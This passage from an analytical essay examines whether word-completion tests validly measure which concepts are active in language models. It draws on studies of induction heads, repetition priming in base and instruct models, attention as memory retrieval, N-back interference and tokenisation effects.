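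To study the noun, researchers would have to keep the structure the same and change the object. They could compare "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney" with "A pilot bought a kite for an attorney", measuring the probability of "dessert" in a later sentence as they add fillers in between. This would test semantic priming, with the same uncertainty about when the model uses the earlier word. But running it alongside the structural test would show whether a noun's influence fades at the same rate as that of a sentence's form. If the rates differed, structural priming would be a poor guide to how long a word such as "pie" affects the model.

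## What does repeating a word do to a language model?

Rob's story contains the word "dishes", so a model may complete D _ _ _ _ _ by copying that word, whether or not the concept is active. Interpreting such answers requires knowing how models repeat words.

### How models copy

Each layer of a model contains several attention heads, which operate side by side and can draw on different earlier positions. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a type called an induction head, which continues sequences that have occurred before. Suppose the text is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and each word is one token. Two heads in different layers together predict "sat":

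1. A head in an earlier layer copies information from each token to the next position, so the position of "sat" also carries information about "cat".
2. At the second "cat", the induction head compares the current token with this information and finds a match at "sat".
3. The induction head attends to that position and makes "sat" more probable as the next token.

The same rule works for any pair of tokens, whatever they mean. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing attention heads on repeated sequences of random tokens. Switching off these heads made small models much worse at using earlier text. Their evidence for large models is mostly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar test on artificial sequences. Without induction heads, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted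 tokens no better than chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

The simple rule doesn't quite cover D _ _ _ _ _. In the story, "dishes" follows "the", but the test item ends in blanks, so the model must first connect the letters with the word. If the model writes the word in pieces, though, an induction head can help finish it after the first piece.

Copying can also involve meaning. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found heads that copy whole words instead of single tokens. Disabling these heads made Llama 2 worse at translating words and giving synonyms, but it could still copy random tokens. Disabling the token-level heads had the opposite effect, and the model began to paraphrase sentences it was supposed to copy. Neither change harmed its copying of ordinary English words, so a copied word doesn't show which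 heads produced it.

Feucht and colleagues also took the output of the word-level heads while the model translated a word from Spanish to Italian, then inserted it while the model translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model tended to give the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. This is good evidence that the heads carry something close to a concept. However, the heads retrieve it from the earlier text when the model needs the next word, so it may not have been active in between.

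Training can also make a model worse at copying earlier text without preventing it from using that text in more abstract ways. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a training method that reduced accuracy at repeating random tokens by 66%, although the model still developed abstract ways of learning from its prompt.

### Repetition in sentence completion

In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) measured repetition priming in seven base and eight instruct models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Phi and Qwen families. The models have 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and none is newer than 2024.

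In one of their two tasks, the models completed sentences such as "James had to see his doctor about his ___", where the target was "rash". In earlier norms, only 5% to 15% of people had completed each sentence with its target. Each of the 21 targets was the answer to four different sentences, separated by 1, 3 or 7 filler sentences. Each series began with an empty context, and the prompt kept the earlier sentences and their answers, so the target had already appeared three times before the model completed the fourth sentence. The priming score is the target's log-probability in the fourth sentence minus its log-probability in the first.

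Ren and Wang don't state the base of their logarithms, but the software they used normally returns natural logarithms. The table gives each score with the corresponding ratio of probabilities, assuming the logarithms are natural.

| Model | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 2.11 (8 times) | 1.78 (6 times) |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 2.42 (11 times) | 1.32 (3.7 times) |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 2.78 (16 times) | 1.14 (3.1 times) |
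| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 2.95 (19 times) | 0.61 (1.8 times) |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 3.71 (41 times) | 1.85 (6 times) |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 3.24 (26 times) | 1.41 (4 times) |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 4.12 (62 times) | 1.02 (2.8 times) |

Phi-4, tested only as an instruct model, scored 1.62. Repetition helped every model, but in every pair of base and instruct models it helped the base version more. In the Qwen family, this gap widened with model size.

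In a similar task, 38 people read complete sentences containing the target and later filled the gap in a different sentence. They produced the target 11.2% of the time without having read it, 28.4% after reading it once and 41.7% after reading it three times. The last rate is 3.7 times the baseline, which is within the range for the instruct models. Ren and Wang advise against comparing the effect sizes, because a production rate and a probability are different measures.

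They compare the effect of lag instead. None of the base models showed a reliable effect of lag. In all eight instruct models, priming weakened as the number of fillers grew, and six of these trends remained significant after correction for multiple tests. For Llama 3, the estimated decline from one filler to seven makes the target about a third as probable. People's production rate fell by 2.1 percentage points per filler but was still 19.8% after seven fillers, well above the baseline.

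### Practice with the task

The score also includes an effect unrelated to the repeated word. For the first sentence, only the instruction indicates what kind of answer to give. By the fourth, the prompt also contains between 6 and 24 completed examples, which show that a single word follows each sentence. Instruct models would probably answer with a single word given only the instruction, but a base model might produce something else, such as a longer answer.

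A probability can't exceed 1, so a 62-fold increase means that Llama 3's base version typically began by giving the target a probability below about 1.6%, well below the 5% to 15% of people who had given these words. Some of the increase, and some of the difference between base and instruct models, could therefore come from learning what kind of answer to give.

Practice could also hide an effect of lag. Longer lags weaken the connection to the earlier word but provide more examples of the task. In a base model, the two effects might roughly cancel out. Ren and Wang tested each sentence alone, but a better comparison would use the same number of preceding examples and a target that had not yet appeared.

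Copying earlier answers indiscriminately is a less convincing explanation. The target makes up half of the earlier answers with one filler between repetitions, but only an eighth with seven. If a base model were equally likely to copy any earlier answer, the target's log-probability would be 1.39 lower at the longer lag. The fitted trends imply a drop of at most 0.18. Unless practice offset nearly all of the difference, the base models must have favoured the target because it fitted the sentence or had appeared more than once.

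### Repetition in classification

In the other task, the models classified 182 nouns as living or nonliving. Each word appeared four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other words in between. The score was the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the incorrect one, and priming was the change in this score since the word's first appearance.

By the fourth appearance, the base models had gained between 5.04 and 6.89, which multiplies the odds of the correct label by roughly 150 to 980. The instruct models ranged from a gain of 3.80 in Phi-4 to a loss of 4.14 in the largest Qwen model. The score also fell for Mistral's instruct version. A model whose score falls can still answer correctly. For example, a drop from 10 to 5.86 would leave the correct label 99.7% probable.

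Forty people classified ten of the words used with the models. When a word was repeated, their average response time fell from 648 to 539 milliseconds and their accuracy rose from 92.3% to 97.1%. The reduction was smaller at longer lags, but repetition never slowed them down. The human and model tests aren't fully comparable, even though they share words, because a researcher can clear a model's context before each new word but can't clear a person's memory.

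The classification task is especially open to copying. The prompt is a list in which "tiger" is followed by the answer "living". When "tiger" comes up again, the model can find the earlier entry and repeat its answer without classifying anything.

Ren and Wang tested this by replacing all the earlier answers with dots while leaving the words in place. Average priming across the repeated appearances fell from 4.69 to 0.70 in the base models, so only 15% of it remained. Most of the original effect therefore depended on the earlier answers and not on the repeated word alone. (The missing answers had also served as examples of the task, so copying may not account for the whole of the lost 85%.)

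The remaining 15% is better evidence that the repeated word itself has an effect, and it seems to depend on lag. In six of the seven base models, it was 18% to 26% smaller with 15 intervening words than with one. This decline weakens the claim that lag does not affect priming in base models, although Ren and Wang do not report a significance test for it.

Without the earlier answers in the prompt, all eight instruct models became less confident on average when a word was repeated. Ren and Wang suggest that an instruct model treats the missing answer as evidence against its earlier judgment. But a list of unanswered questions is an odd prompt and might reduce the model's confidence about any word. Testing new words at the same positions would show whether repetition contributed to the drop.

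Their other test did include new words. They taught the models to label living things A and nonliving things B, then reversed the labels, so that copying an old answer would produce a mistake. The base version of Llama 3 still favoured the correct label more strongly for words it had already seen (a score of 5.02) than for new words (4.02). This is their best evidence for an effect of repeating a word that doesn't depend on copying its earlier answer, but the effect was significant in only three of the seven base models and in none of the instruct models.

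The same test also shows how much practice can matter. Llama 3 scored 0.98 when it first saw the original words. It scored 4.02 on new words, which suggests that about three-quarters of the later increase came from experience with the task. Practice probably matters less with familiar labels such as "living", but the main experiment doesn't measure how much less.

### Removing attention heads

Ren and Wang then looked for the attention heads responsible for the effect in two pairs of models. They ranked the heads by how well their attention to a word's earlier appearances predicted the amount of priming for that word, and switched off the top ten. As a control, they switched off ten random heads. The table shows priming at the fourth appearance in the classification task.

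| Model | All heads active | Top ten off | Ten random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, base | 6.89 | 2.62 | 6.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 5.52 | 1.84 | 5.21 |
| Llama 3, instruct | 2.05 | 1.97 | 2.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruct | 2.31 | 2.14 | 2.25 |

The base models lost about two-thirds of their priming. This is strong evidence that a few heads produce much of the effect in these models, because Llama 3 has over a thousand heads. But the earlier answers were in the prompt again, so these heads may mainly help the model find and copy an answer. Testing them on repeated random tokens, as Olsson and colleagues did, would show whether they are induction heads.

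The small effect in the instruct models is harder to interpret. Attention to earlier appearances hardly predicted priming in these models, with correlations below 0.12 in magnitude. If Ren and Wang ranked the heads separately in each model, as their description suggests, the top ten in an instruct model may have been little better than a random choice. Switching off the heads they found in the matching base model would be a fairer test.

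### Automatic and controlled processing

Ren and Wang conclude that base models process repeated words automatically and instruct models process them in a controlled way. They call processing automatic when the word itself triggers the effect, regardless of what comes between its occurrences. Controlled processing would involve reassessing the word in its context and would be easier to disrupt.

The terms summarise the pattern but don't explain it very well. In people, weakening with lag isn't a reliable sign of control, since automatic semantic priming appears when the target closely follows the prime. Ren and Wang's participants classified words in little more than half a second, and their priming also weakened with lag. Finding and reusing earlier answers explains most of the base models' classification results without a special kind of processing. The results also don't show that instruct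 models reassess in a separate step.

Ren and Wang acknowledge that instruct models may instead have learned to avoid repetition. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked models for more facts than existed, such as 25 colours in the Olympic rings. Instruct models generally repeated themselves less than base models and invented more answers. A similar tendency could lower the probability of a target that had already appeared as an answer.

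But a general tendency to avoid repeating words doesn't explain all of the results. It should hurt performance most in sentence completion, where the model has to repeat the target. Yet repetition helped every instruct model there, and two became less confident in classification, where both labels recur constantly. Perhaps instruct models react to being asked the same question again, which in a conversation often means that the first answer was wrong. Ren and Wang also put the instruct models' prompts in a chat format, so running the same models without it would help separate the effect of the format from that of the training.

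Models can learn to suppress repeated words even without instruction training. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes heads in GPT-2 Small that lower the probability of words other heads are copying. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) found that copying develops before suppression during training. In its test sentences, the correct continuation was a name other than the repeated one. In the largest model, one head gave 53% of its attention to the second occurrence of the repeated name while making that name less probable. Attention to an earlier word can therefore make repeating it more or less likely, which may be why total attention predicts so little in instruct models.

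### Similar repetitions from different processes

People and models can make very similar predictions until a text starts to repeat. In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) showed 100 people short passages two to four times, one word at a time, and occasionally asked them for the next word. For one passage, the word-by-word accuracy of people and GPT-2 had a correlation of 0.87 on the first presentation, 0.24 on the second and 0.05 on the third. People improved gradually, while GPT-2 was almost perfect after a single presentation.

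Attention typical of induction heads appeared abruptly in the sixth of GPT-2's 12 layers. Vaidya and colleagues changed that layer to give recent words more weight. The model's correlation with people on later presentations rose by about 0.2, but the model became considerably worse at predicting ordinary text. Similar changes to other layers, including layers before the sixth, also made GPT-2 more like people, so induction heads may not be the whole explanation.

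Even identical repetitions within one model can have different causes. Mahaut and Franzon (2025, *Repetitions are not all alike*) gave Pythia models the beginnings of ordinary sentences and kept those that led the model into a loop. They then produced the same loop by showing the model the repeated passage twice. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, confidence was high from the start when the loop arose from ordinary text, but started low and rose sharply when the prompt already contained the repetition. The two cases also relied on partly different attention heads. When the researchers added randomness to the choice of words, the content of the loops that began with ordinary text changed more. Producing a long loop is a different task from completing one word, but these results give a clear reason not to infer a process from a matching output.

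### Less repetition but more leakage

Instruct training appears to weaken repetition priming while strengthening semantic leakage from irrelevant words in the prompt. In sentence completion, the smaller Llama 3 model had a repetition score of 4.12 in its base version and 1.02 in its instruct version. But the instruct version had a higher Leak-Rate than the base version on all three similarity measures that Gonen and colleagues used.

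The effects of model size also differ. In the instruct versions of Qwen 2.5, repetition priming fell steadily as the models grew, while the leakage that Smilga measured tended to rise. In *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025) studied whether the emotional tone of an irrelevant sentence carries over into what Qwen and Llama models write, and found that this kind of leakage decreased in larger models of the same family.

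If repetition priming and leakage both measured how active a concept was, we would expect them to change in the same direction. Their disagreement isn't conclusive, because the prompts and scores differ. Leakage prompts, for instance, usually place the concept just before the answer. A better comparison would use the same prompts for both, such as measuring the probabilities of "koalas" and "eucalyptus" in the same gap later in a text that begins "He likes koalas", before and after instruct training. If training made "koalas" less likely and "eucalyptus" more likely, the completion rate for a repeated word could fall even while its meaning had more influence.

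## How does attention differ from working memory, and what does that do to the task?

A language model still has Rob's story in its input when it completes D _ _ _ _ _, whereas a person has to rely on memory. The model's answer may therefore come from a search of that story that began only when the test item arrived.

### One completion in a transformer

GPT-style models are transformers, which use attention to carry information between positions in the text. As a transformer processes the story, each attention head computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key that later positions can match against and a value that holds the information the head can pass on. The model stores both. They depend only on that token and the text before it, so the key and value for "dishes" don't change as the model processes the rest of the story.

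At the test item, each head computes a third list, the query, from the current position. It compares the query with each stored key, which gives a score s_j for every position j. A function called the softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1:

a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_m exp(s_m).

The head then multiplies each value v_j by its weight and adds up the results:

output = Σ_j a_j v_j.

If most of the attention weight is on "dishes", the output mostly contains information from that position. The model adds this output to its activations at the current position. After the remaining layers process them, those activations determine the probability of each possible next token.

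Suppose "dishes" scores 4 and 50 other positions each score 0. Since exp(4) is about 54.6 and exp(0) is 1, "dishes" gets 54.6/104.6, or 52% of the weight. With 500 other positions it gets 54.6/554.6, or 10%. Its key and value haven't changed, but the weight is now split among more positions. If a better cue, perhaps DI _ _ _ _, raises its score to 8, it gets 86% with the same 500 positions. A completion rate can therefore fall as a text gets longer even though nothing has decayed, and rise again with a better cue.

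A real model has many heads in many layers, and information can reach the test item indirectly. When the model processes "noise" at the end of the story, a head may retrieve information about Rob's washing and add it to the activations there. At the test item, a head in a later layer can then get that information from "noise" instead of from "dishes". This would be the nearest equivalent in a transformer to having the event in mind before the test item arrives.

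### Human working memory

De Langis and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that people maintain information in working memory through sustained activity in neural circuits, whereas a transformer's stored keys and values remain unchanged without further computation.

People can repeat about seven digits but hold only one to three items in the focus of attention at a time, according to research cited in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (Timkey and Linzen, 2023). They have to retrieve anything else before using it.

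People also confuse similar items, which psychologists call interference. Whether memories decay as well is less clear. De Langis and colleagues list rapid decay among the reasons people struggle with working memory tasks. On interference accounts, the items remain available but compete when a person tries to use one of them. Decay and interference are hard to separate because a longer delay usually also brings more material that could interfere.

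Asami and Sugawara (2024), in *What Makes Language Models Good-enough?*, note that the evidence for a similarity between attention and working memory concerns retrieval. They consider it an open question whether attention also resembles how people encode and maintain information. This matters because researchers who use word completion to study narrative focus want to know whether an event was maintained.

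### An answer produced by the test item

The main argument against using word completion to measure active concepts is that the test item itself can cause the retrieval. Two models could have the same stored key and value for "dishes", but only the first model's heads might have retrieved information about Rob's washing by the end of the story. If the letters D _ _ _ _ _ produce a query that strongly matches "dishes", both models write DISHES, so we can't tell from the answer which one had the event in focus.

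A wrong answer is just as ambiguous. The first model might write DRIVER because the letters produced a poor query, even though information about the dishes was present at the last word of the story.

One reply is that human memory also depends on cues, as the compound-cue account of priming holds. Cue-based retrieval theories of reading similarly claim that each new word provides cues, and the reader retrieves whichever earlier item matches them best.

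Timkey and Linzen, building on a proposal by Ryu and Lewis, map this onto attention. The query corresponds to the cues, the keys to the features of items in memory, and the attention score to an item's activation. For example, a reader who reaches "are" in "The key to the cabinets are on the table" needs a plural subject. "Key" is the subject and "cabinets" is plural, so each matches one cue. Readers sometimes retrieve "cabinets" by mistake and miss the grammatical error, which would explain why they read "are" faster here than in "The key to the cabinet are on the table".

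The smallest GPT-2 model has 144 attention heads, which would amount to 144 retrievals per word, while cue-based theories allow only one or two. Timkey and Linzen therefore built a recurrent network with a single attention head and trained it on about 103 million words. Although the training didn't label subjects, the head gave its largest weight to the verb's subject more often than chance would predict. Its attention also reproduced interference effects from an experiment with people. Some of these effects involved meaning. For example, people judge "The drawer with the knife cut the bread" more plausible than the same sentence with "handle" in place of "knife".

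Attention can also help predict how long people take to read a word. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2025), in *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval*, measured how widely a model spreads its attention over the earlier words. Their score, normalised attention entropy, is 0 when all the weight is on one word and 1 when every word has equal weight. If attention resembles human retrieval, people should read more slowly where the score is high, because several earlier words match the retrieval cues.

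Yoshida and colleagues tested this on reading times from 180 people. An increase of one standard deviation in an ordinary transformer's score predicted an extra 1.8 milliseconds per word. The same increase in the score from a model that also attends to whole phrases predicted an extra 2.9 milliseconds. Each model explained some variation in reading times that the other did not, so they suggest that people retrieve from both a record of the words and a record of the sentence structure. The effects are reliable but small compared with the average reading time of 335 milliseconds per word.

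Salvatore and Zhang (2025), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Attention Mechanistically Map to the Architecture of Human Memory*, find a mathematical correspondence between attention in older translation models and part of a theory of human recall. According to the theory, remembering a word brings back the mental context in which the person encountered it, which helps them recall other words. Attention similarly brings back the network's earlier states.

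But this correspondence also causes a problem for the reply. Salvatore and Zhang link the ability to recover an earlier context to a brain region whose damage causes amnesia. Yet patients with amnesia complete studied words about as well as other people. If attention resembles the process those patients have lost, it is closer to deliberate recall than to the kind of memory that word completion usually measures in people.

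### What the argument establishes

If "accessible" means that a concept is readily used given the cues present, the argument does little to undermine the task, because the letters are one of those cues. But a completion rate applies only to that cue, and another question about Rob might produce a different result.

If "accessible" means already active before the cue, the argument holds. People also retrieve from cues, but that makes the same inference uncertain for people rather than justifying it for models.

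Researchers could test whether information had already moved to later positions by preventing the test item and the answer from attending to the sentence about Rob, while leaving the rest of the story accessible. If DISHES remained more likely than after an unrelated story, later positions must have carried something about the event. This would not show that the concept was active there, since a position can contain information that the model never uses.

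### Finding an item without using it

In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis and colleagues also gave their six models the N-back task, in which participants judge whether each letter in a series matches the one N positions earlier. In the series K, R, T, R, the last letter is a match if N is 2. With N = 2, the models were 68% to 89% accurate, compared with roughly 91% for people. With N = 3, the models scored 67% to 85% and people about 75%.

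Researchers have proposed two explanations. Gong and Zhang's *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* proposes the precision account, in which attention spreads to the wrong letters. In the interference account, the model finds the right letter, but information from the others affects its decision.

*Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports the second explanation. Like people, the models did worse when they had more items to remember and were biased towards recent ones. Inside the models, the representations of different items overlapped, so correct recall depended on suppressing the irrelevant ones. Reducing the information about the items' content improved performance. Xiong and colleagues also trained a transformer with only two layers to do their working memory tasks perfectly, so attention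 alone does not impose the limit.

Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, tested the two accounts against each other in 15 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt contained three solved examples and then a test series of 24 letters, with the correct answer shown after every earlier letter. Some letters were lures, which repeated an earlier letter at the wrong distance. For instance, if N is 2, the last letter in R, T, M, R is a lure.

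Gong measured performance with d′, the distance between a model's responses to matches and non-matches, divided by their spread. A score of 0 means the model can't tell matches from non-matches. The median fell from 2.57 with N = 1 to 0.91 with N = 4 and 0.52 with N = 6. With N = 2, the models wrongly reported a match for a median of 79% of lures one position from the target, but for 4% of other non-matches.

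Gong then examined the five attention heads that mattered most for the task. When a model missed a true match, these heads were usually attending to the right letter. They attended elsewhere in a median of 16%, 7% and 8% of misses with N = 2, 3 and 4. In 41% to 57% of misses, the heads attended to the right letter but their output already favoured the wrong answer. In another 27% to 43%, their output favoured the right answer, but later layers lost that preference.

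The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, is an important exception. It attended elsewhere in 68% of misses with N = 2 and 51% with N = 3. GPT-2 Large showed a similar pattern, but Gong left it out of the medians because its top heads attended to none of the relevant positions. The test is also fairly lenient, because it counts attention as on target if the target gets at least as much as each of its two neighbours, even if most of the attention goes to other parts of the prompt.

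Lures produced a different pattern. In 91% to 96% of false alarms, a neighbouring position, usually the lure, received more attention than the target. Gong attributes this to heads that attend to an earlier copy of the current letter, wherever it is. That copy is at the target position on a true match but at the wrong distance on a lure, and the model has to detect the difference.

The models had the information they needed to distinguish matches from lures. Gong trained linear probes to do this from the internal activations at the current letter. Given one random match and one random lure, the best probe ranked them correctly a median of 100% of the time for N = 2 and 98% for N = 3. The models' own preferences ranked them correctly only 63% and 58% of the time, where chance is 50%. Even when a model mistook a lure for a match, the probe identified it as a lure in 95% of cases with N = 2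 and 86% with N = 3.

Gong also changed the models' internal computations. In the table, positive numbers mean better performance.

| Change to the model | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Concentrate the attention of the top three heads | +0.05 |
| Remove half of the information about which letters the non-targets are | +0.60 |
| Remove the same amount of random information | −0.03 |
| Replace the output of the top ten heads with its average | −0.93 |
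| Do the same to ten random heads | 0.00 |

Removing information about non-target letters improved d′ in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. With N = 3, it raised Qwen2.5-14B's d′ from 1.60 to 3.38, above the unmodified model's 2.42 with N = 2. Concentrating attention hardly helped. When Gong changed every head at once, spreading attention slightly more widely usually worked best.

These results are strong evidence that competing letters impair the models' answers, but weaker evidence that attention goes to the right place. To remove information from every letter except the target, Gong had to specify the target, which also gives the model a large hint. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, whose median rate fell from 23% to 9%, while the rate of correctly reported matches hardly changed. In most false alarms, attention had gone to the wrong letter, and blurring that letter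 should help under either the precision account or the interference account.

The failure of concentrated attention isn't decisive either, because if a head attends to repeated letters, concentrating its attention may only direct it more strongly to the lure. The safest conclusion is that the models detect repeated letters and compute their positions, but make little use of those positions when they answer. The probe results support this and don't depend on either intervention.

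Smaller models trained from scratch show when the precision account could apply. A single attention layer without further processing can only average information from different positions, which isn't enough to tell whether two letters are the same. With a second layer, the model can copy the target letter to the current position and compare it with the letter there. In Gong's tests, performance declined as N increased in one-layer models but stayed high in suitably designed two-layer models. All the language models in the study have at least six layers.

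### Why completions fell by the end of the story

Gong's results suggest that a model may fail to write DISHES even if it attends to "dishes" and has the information it needs. In the narrative experiment, completions fell at the end of the story, which de Langis and colleagues interpreted as a loss of attention to the first event. But at least four explanations are possible, and each leads to a different prediction.

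| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model loses focus on Rob's activity | Completions stay high if an equally long continuation keeps Rob at the sink without mentioning dishes |
| Attention is spread over more text | Any extra text reduces attention to "dishes" and completions together, and concentrating attention restores both |
| Other words compete | With length held constant, more words that fit the letters reduce completions and appear as answers, even if attention to "dishes" stays the same |
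| Instruction training makes repetition weaken with lag | Base versions of the same models show little or no fall |

Lost focus is a possible explanation, but little evidence supports it specifically. A model that keeps unfinished events in focus should show a smaller fall after "was washing" than after "washed", and the experiment showed no reliable difference. The continuation in the first test would also need a control that mentions words such as "sink" and "soap" in connection with Alisha, because these words could prime DISHES by themselves.

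Diluted attention could explain a fall of about the right size, depending on how much else is in the prompt. The open version of Rob's story has 37 words through "dishes" and 98 by the end. If "dishes" has an attention score of 4 and every other word has a score of 0, its share of the attention falls from 60% to 36%. But if the instructions add 200 words in both conditions, the fall is only from 19% to 16%. The share of attention is also not the probability of writing the word. And models that can repeat 50 digits can pick out individual items when a task requires it.

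If the researchers sent the whole printed template at once, the model answered only at the end in both conditions, but the letters came after 37 words of the story in one condition and after 98 in the other. An attention head could have retrieved "dishes" when the model processed the early letters. The stored result would not have changed as the story continued, so the model could have used it when it answered.

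Competition between words has more experimental support. *Unable to Forget* (2025) reports that retrieval became steadily less accurate as interfering items increased, in models with 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters. It attributes the decline to interference rather than total input length, which counts against simple dilution.

However, *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that in all 39 models it compared, earlier material disrupted memory for later material more than the reverse. People typically show the opposite pattern in comparable tests. The rest of Rob's story comes after "dishes," so it should cause the weaker kind of interference.

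Rob's story also contains a competitor that fits D _ _ _ _ _, the word "duties" in the second sentence. It comes before "dishes", so it was present at both test positions, and no new word after "dishes" fits the letters. The later text could still suggest words that it doesn't contain, such as DINNER after Alisha's failed lunch date. If competition caused the fall, such words should appear more often among the late answers. The models' existing responses are enough to check this.

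Instruction training is also a plausible cause. The experiment's prompt required the models to follow detailed instructions, so they were probably all instruct models. Ren and Wang found that repetition priming weakened with lag in instruct models but not reliably in base models. The difference remained in the two versions of Llama 3 when they repeated their classification task with three different wordings. Six sentences follow the mention of Rob's dishes. That lag is within the range Ren and Wang tested, although their fillers were separate tasks and not parts of one story.

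This explanation may overlap with diluted attention. Ren and Wang found that larger instruct versions of Qwen2.5 attended less to earlier occurrences of a word, and the largest gave them less attention than an even spread would. Instruction training might therefore weaken repetition priming partly by changing attention. But instruction training can't explain every decline, because Gong's base models also got worse as N increased.

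Competition and instruction training seem more likely causes of the fall than lost focus, and both may have contributed. The fall is evidence that the models used the word less readily at the late position, but it doesn't show that they had stopped attending to the event.

### Models with a fixed-size memory

Some language models, such as recurrent networks without attention, can't search the earlier text. When such a network reads the letters D _ _ _ _ _, it has only a fixed-size summary of Rob's story. A completion rate above the baseline therefore shows that some trace of the story survived, as it would in a person. It doesn't show that the concept was active before the letters appeared, because the network may use the trace only once it reads them.

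Gong trained several such models on the N-back task. Two kinds of recurrent network with 512 numbers in memory performed almost perfectly for every N from 1 to 6. With only 32 numbers, the d′ of one fell from 8.2 to 1.8 as N increased, while the other barely declined. A state-space model, a newer design whose memory updates depend on the current input, fell from 8.2 to 2.9 even with 512 numbers. Performance can therefore decline with distance in models without attention, but a fixed-size memory doesn't make that decline inevitable.

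These networks learned only the N-back task, so we can't use their scores to predict how a language model would handle Rob's story. A fair comparison would use a transformer and a fixed-size model that were trained on the same text and could both complete words reliably when the story was short. Researchers could then test each model at the end of the full story with D _ _ _ _ _ and DI _ _ _ _, measuring a separate baseline for each item. If the extra letter restored the priming effect only in the transformer, then the transformer probably still had the word but had failed to retrieve it, while the fixed-size model had probably lost it.

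## What else can change a model's completions?

A model can fail to write DISHES because it is bad at matching words to letters or misunderstands the instructions. It can also write DISHES because the test was in its training data. These causes don't depend on whether a story made the concept more accessible, and they can all differ between the models or prompts a researcher compares.

### Letters inside tokens

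A person can see that DOCTOR fits D _ _ _ _ _, but a model receives tokens instead of letters. GPT-2 has a single token for "doctor", according to *TokSuite* (2025), but splits the misspelling "doctro" into "doct" and "ro". Most tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, first divide it at spaces, so D _ _ _ _ _ becomes at least six tokens, none of which is the token for "doctor". Capitals add another mismatch, because tokenisers usually treat "dishes" and "DISHES" as different strings.

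Models still learn a lot about spelling, and *Broken Tokens?* (2025) describes a likely reason. GPT-2 has one token for "dictionary" but splits "dictionaries" into "diction" and "aries". The two words share no token, so learning their letters helps the model relate them.

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, trained linear probes to read a word's spelling from the activations of 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one test, they took the activations at the word itself, in a sentence that contained no question about it. In every model, the probes identified the word's first, last and most frequent letters better than simple predictors that used facts such as its length. About 70% of this advantage was already present in the embedding, the list of numbers that a model looks up for each token before any further processing.

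At the word itself, a probe for the word's length did hardly any better than a guess based on which letters the word contained. When the prompt asked for the length and gave three solved examples, a probe at the answer position beat that guess by 38 percentage points. Models therefore seem to work out a word's length when they need it, although a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form. To complete D _ _ _ _ _ with "dishes", a model has to know that the word begins with D and has six letters.

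Small models are also worse at using the letter information they encode. When asked for a word's last letter after three examples, the smallest models were 42 percentage points less accurate than the probes, so they were right at most 58% of the time. The largest models were right about 98% of the time. A completion rate that rises with model size could therefore reflect better spelling.

Some words are harder for models than for people. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave models the New York Times Spelling Bee, in which players make words from seven letters. Between 83% and 91% of human players, some of whom may have used the game's hints, found "data", "loll" and "acai", but 94% to 98% of the model configurations missed them. The beginnings of words, which stems test, may also be harder than the rest.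 In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026), a probe for letters was 75% accurate on tokens that begin a word and 86% accurate on later tokens, because earlier letters limit what can follow.

Keeping the target the same across conditions removes these differences between words, but not differences between models. Another option is to accept any word that begins with the given letters, whatever its length. More words would then compete with the target, and researchers could no longer use human norms for the original item.

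Shared tokens can also produce what looks like an effect of meaning. Haslett, Chan and Hsiao, in *Large Language Model Tokens are Psychologically Salient*, studied word pairs in 17 languages. The French words "aspirine" and "morphine", for example, share a token because GPT-4o splits them into "aspir" + "ine" and "morph" + "ine". They compared GPT-4o's ratings of how related two words are with a standard measure of similarity in meaning. The correlation was 0.22 for pairs that shared no token, but only 0.05 for pairs that shared one. GPT-4o tended to rate unrelated words as related if they shared a token.

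People respond to some of the same tokens that language models use. They recognised a word faster after one that ended in the same token, and the benefit was larger than the overlap in letters alone would predict. In English word association, people who can't think of a related word sometimes give one that sounds similar, such as "urinal" for "diurnal". Shared tokens predicted these answers, but other shared letter strings did not. These findings don't help a researcher who wants to attribute priming to meaning.

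The simplest control is to exclude primes that share a token with the target. In Haslett and colleagues' data, this would remove 11.5% of related pairs for GPT-4o and 14.3% for Llama 3. In English, it would remove at most two of 2,000 pairs. Researchers would have to repeat the check for each tokeniser.

### Two parts of a completion rate

A hit requires the model to produce a real word that fits the letters and blanks, and that word has to be the target. The completion rate is therefore a product:

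target rate = P(item handled correctly) × P(target chosen | item handled correctly).

Suppose two models choose the target equally often when they handle the item correctly, but one handles it correctly much more often.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Item handled correctly | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Target chosen if handled correctly, after the story | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Target rate after the story | 0.54 | 0.30 |
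| Target chosen if handled correctly, after an unrelated story | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Baseline completion rate | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Target rate minus baseline | 0.36 | 0.20 |
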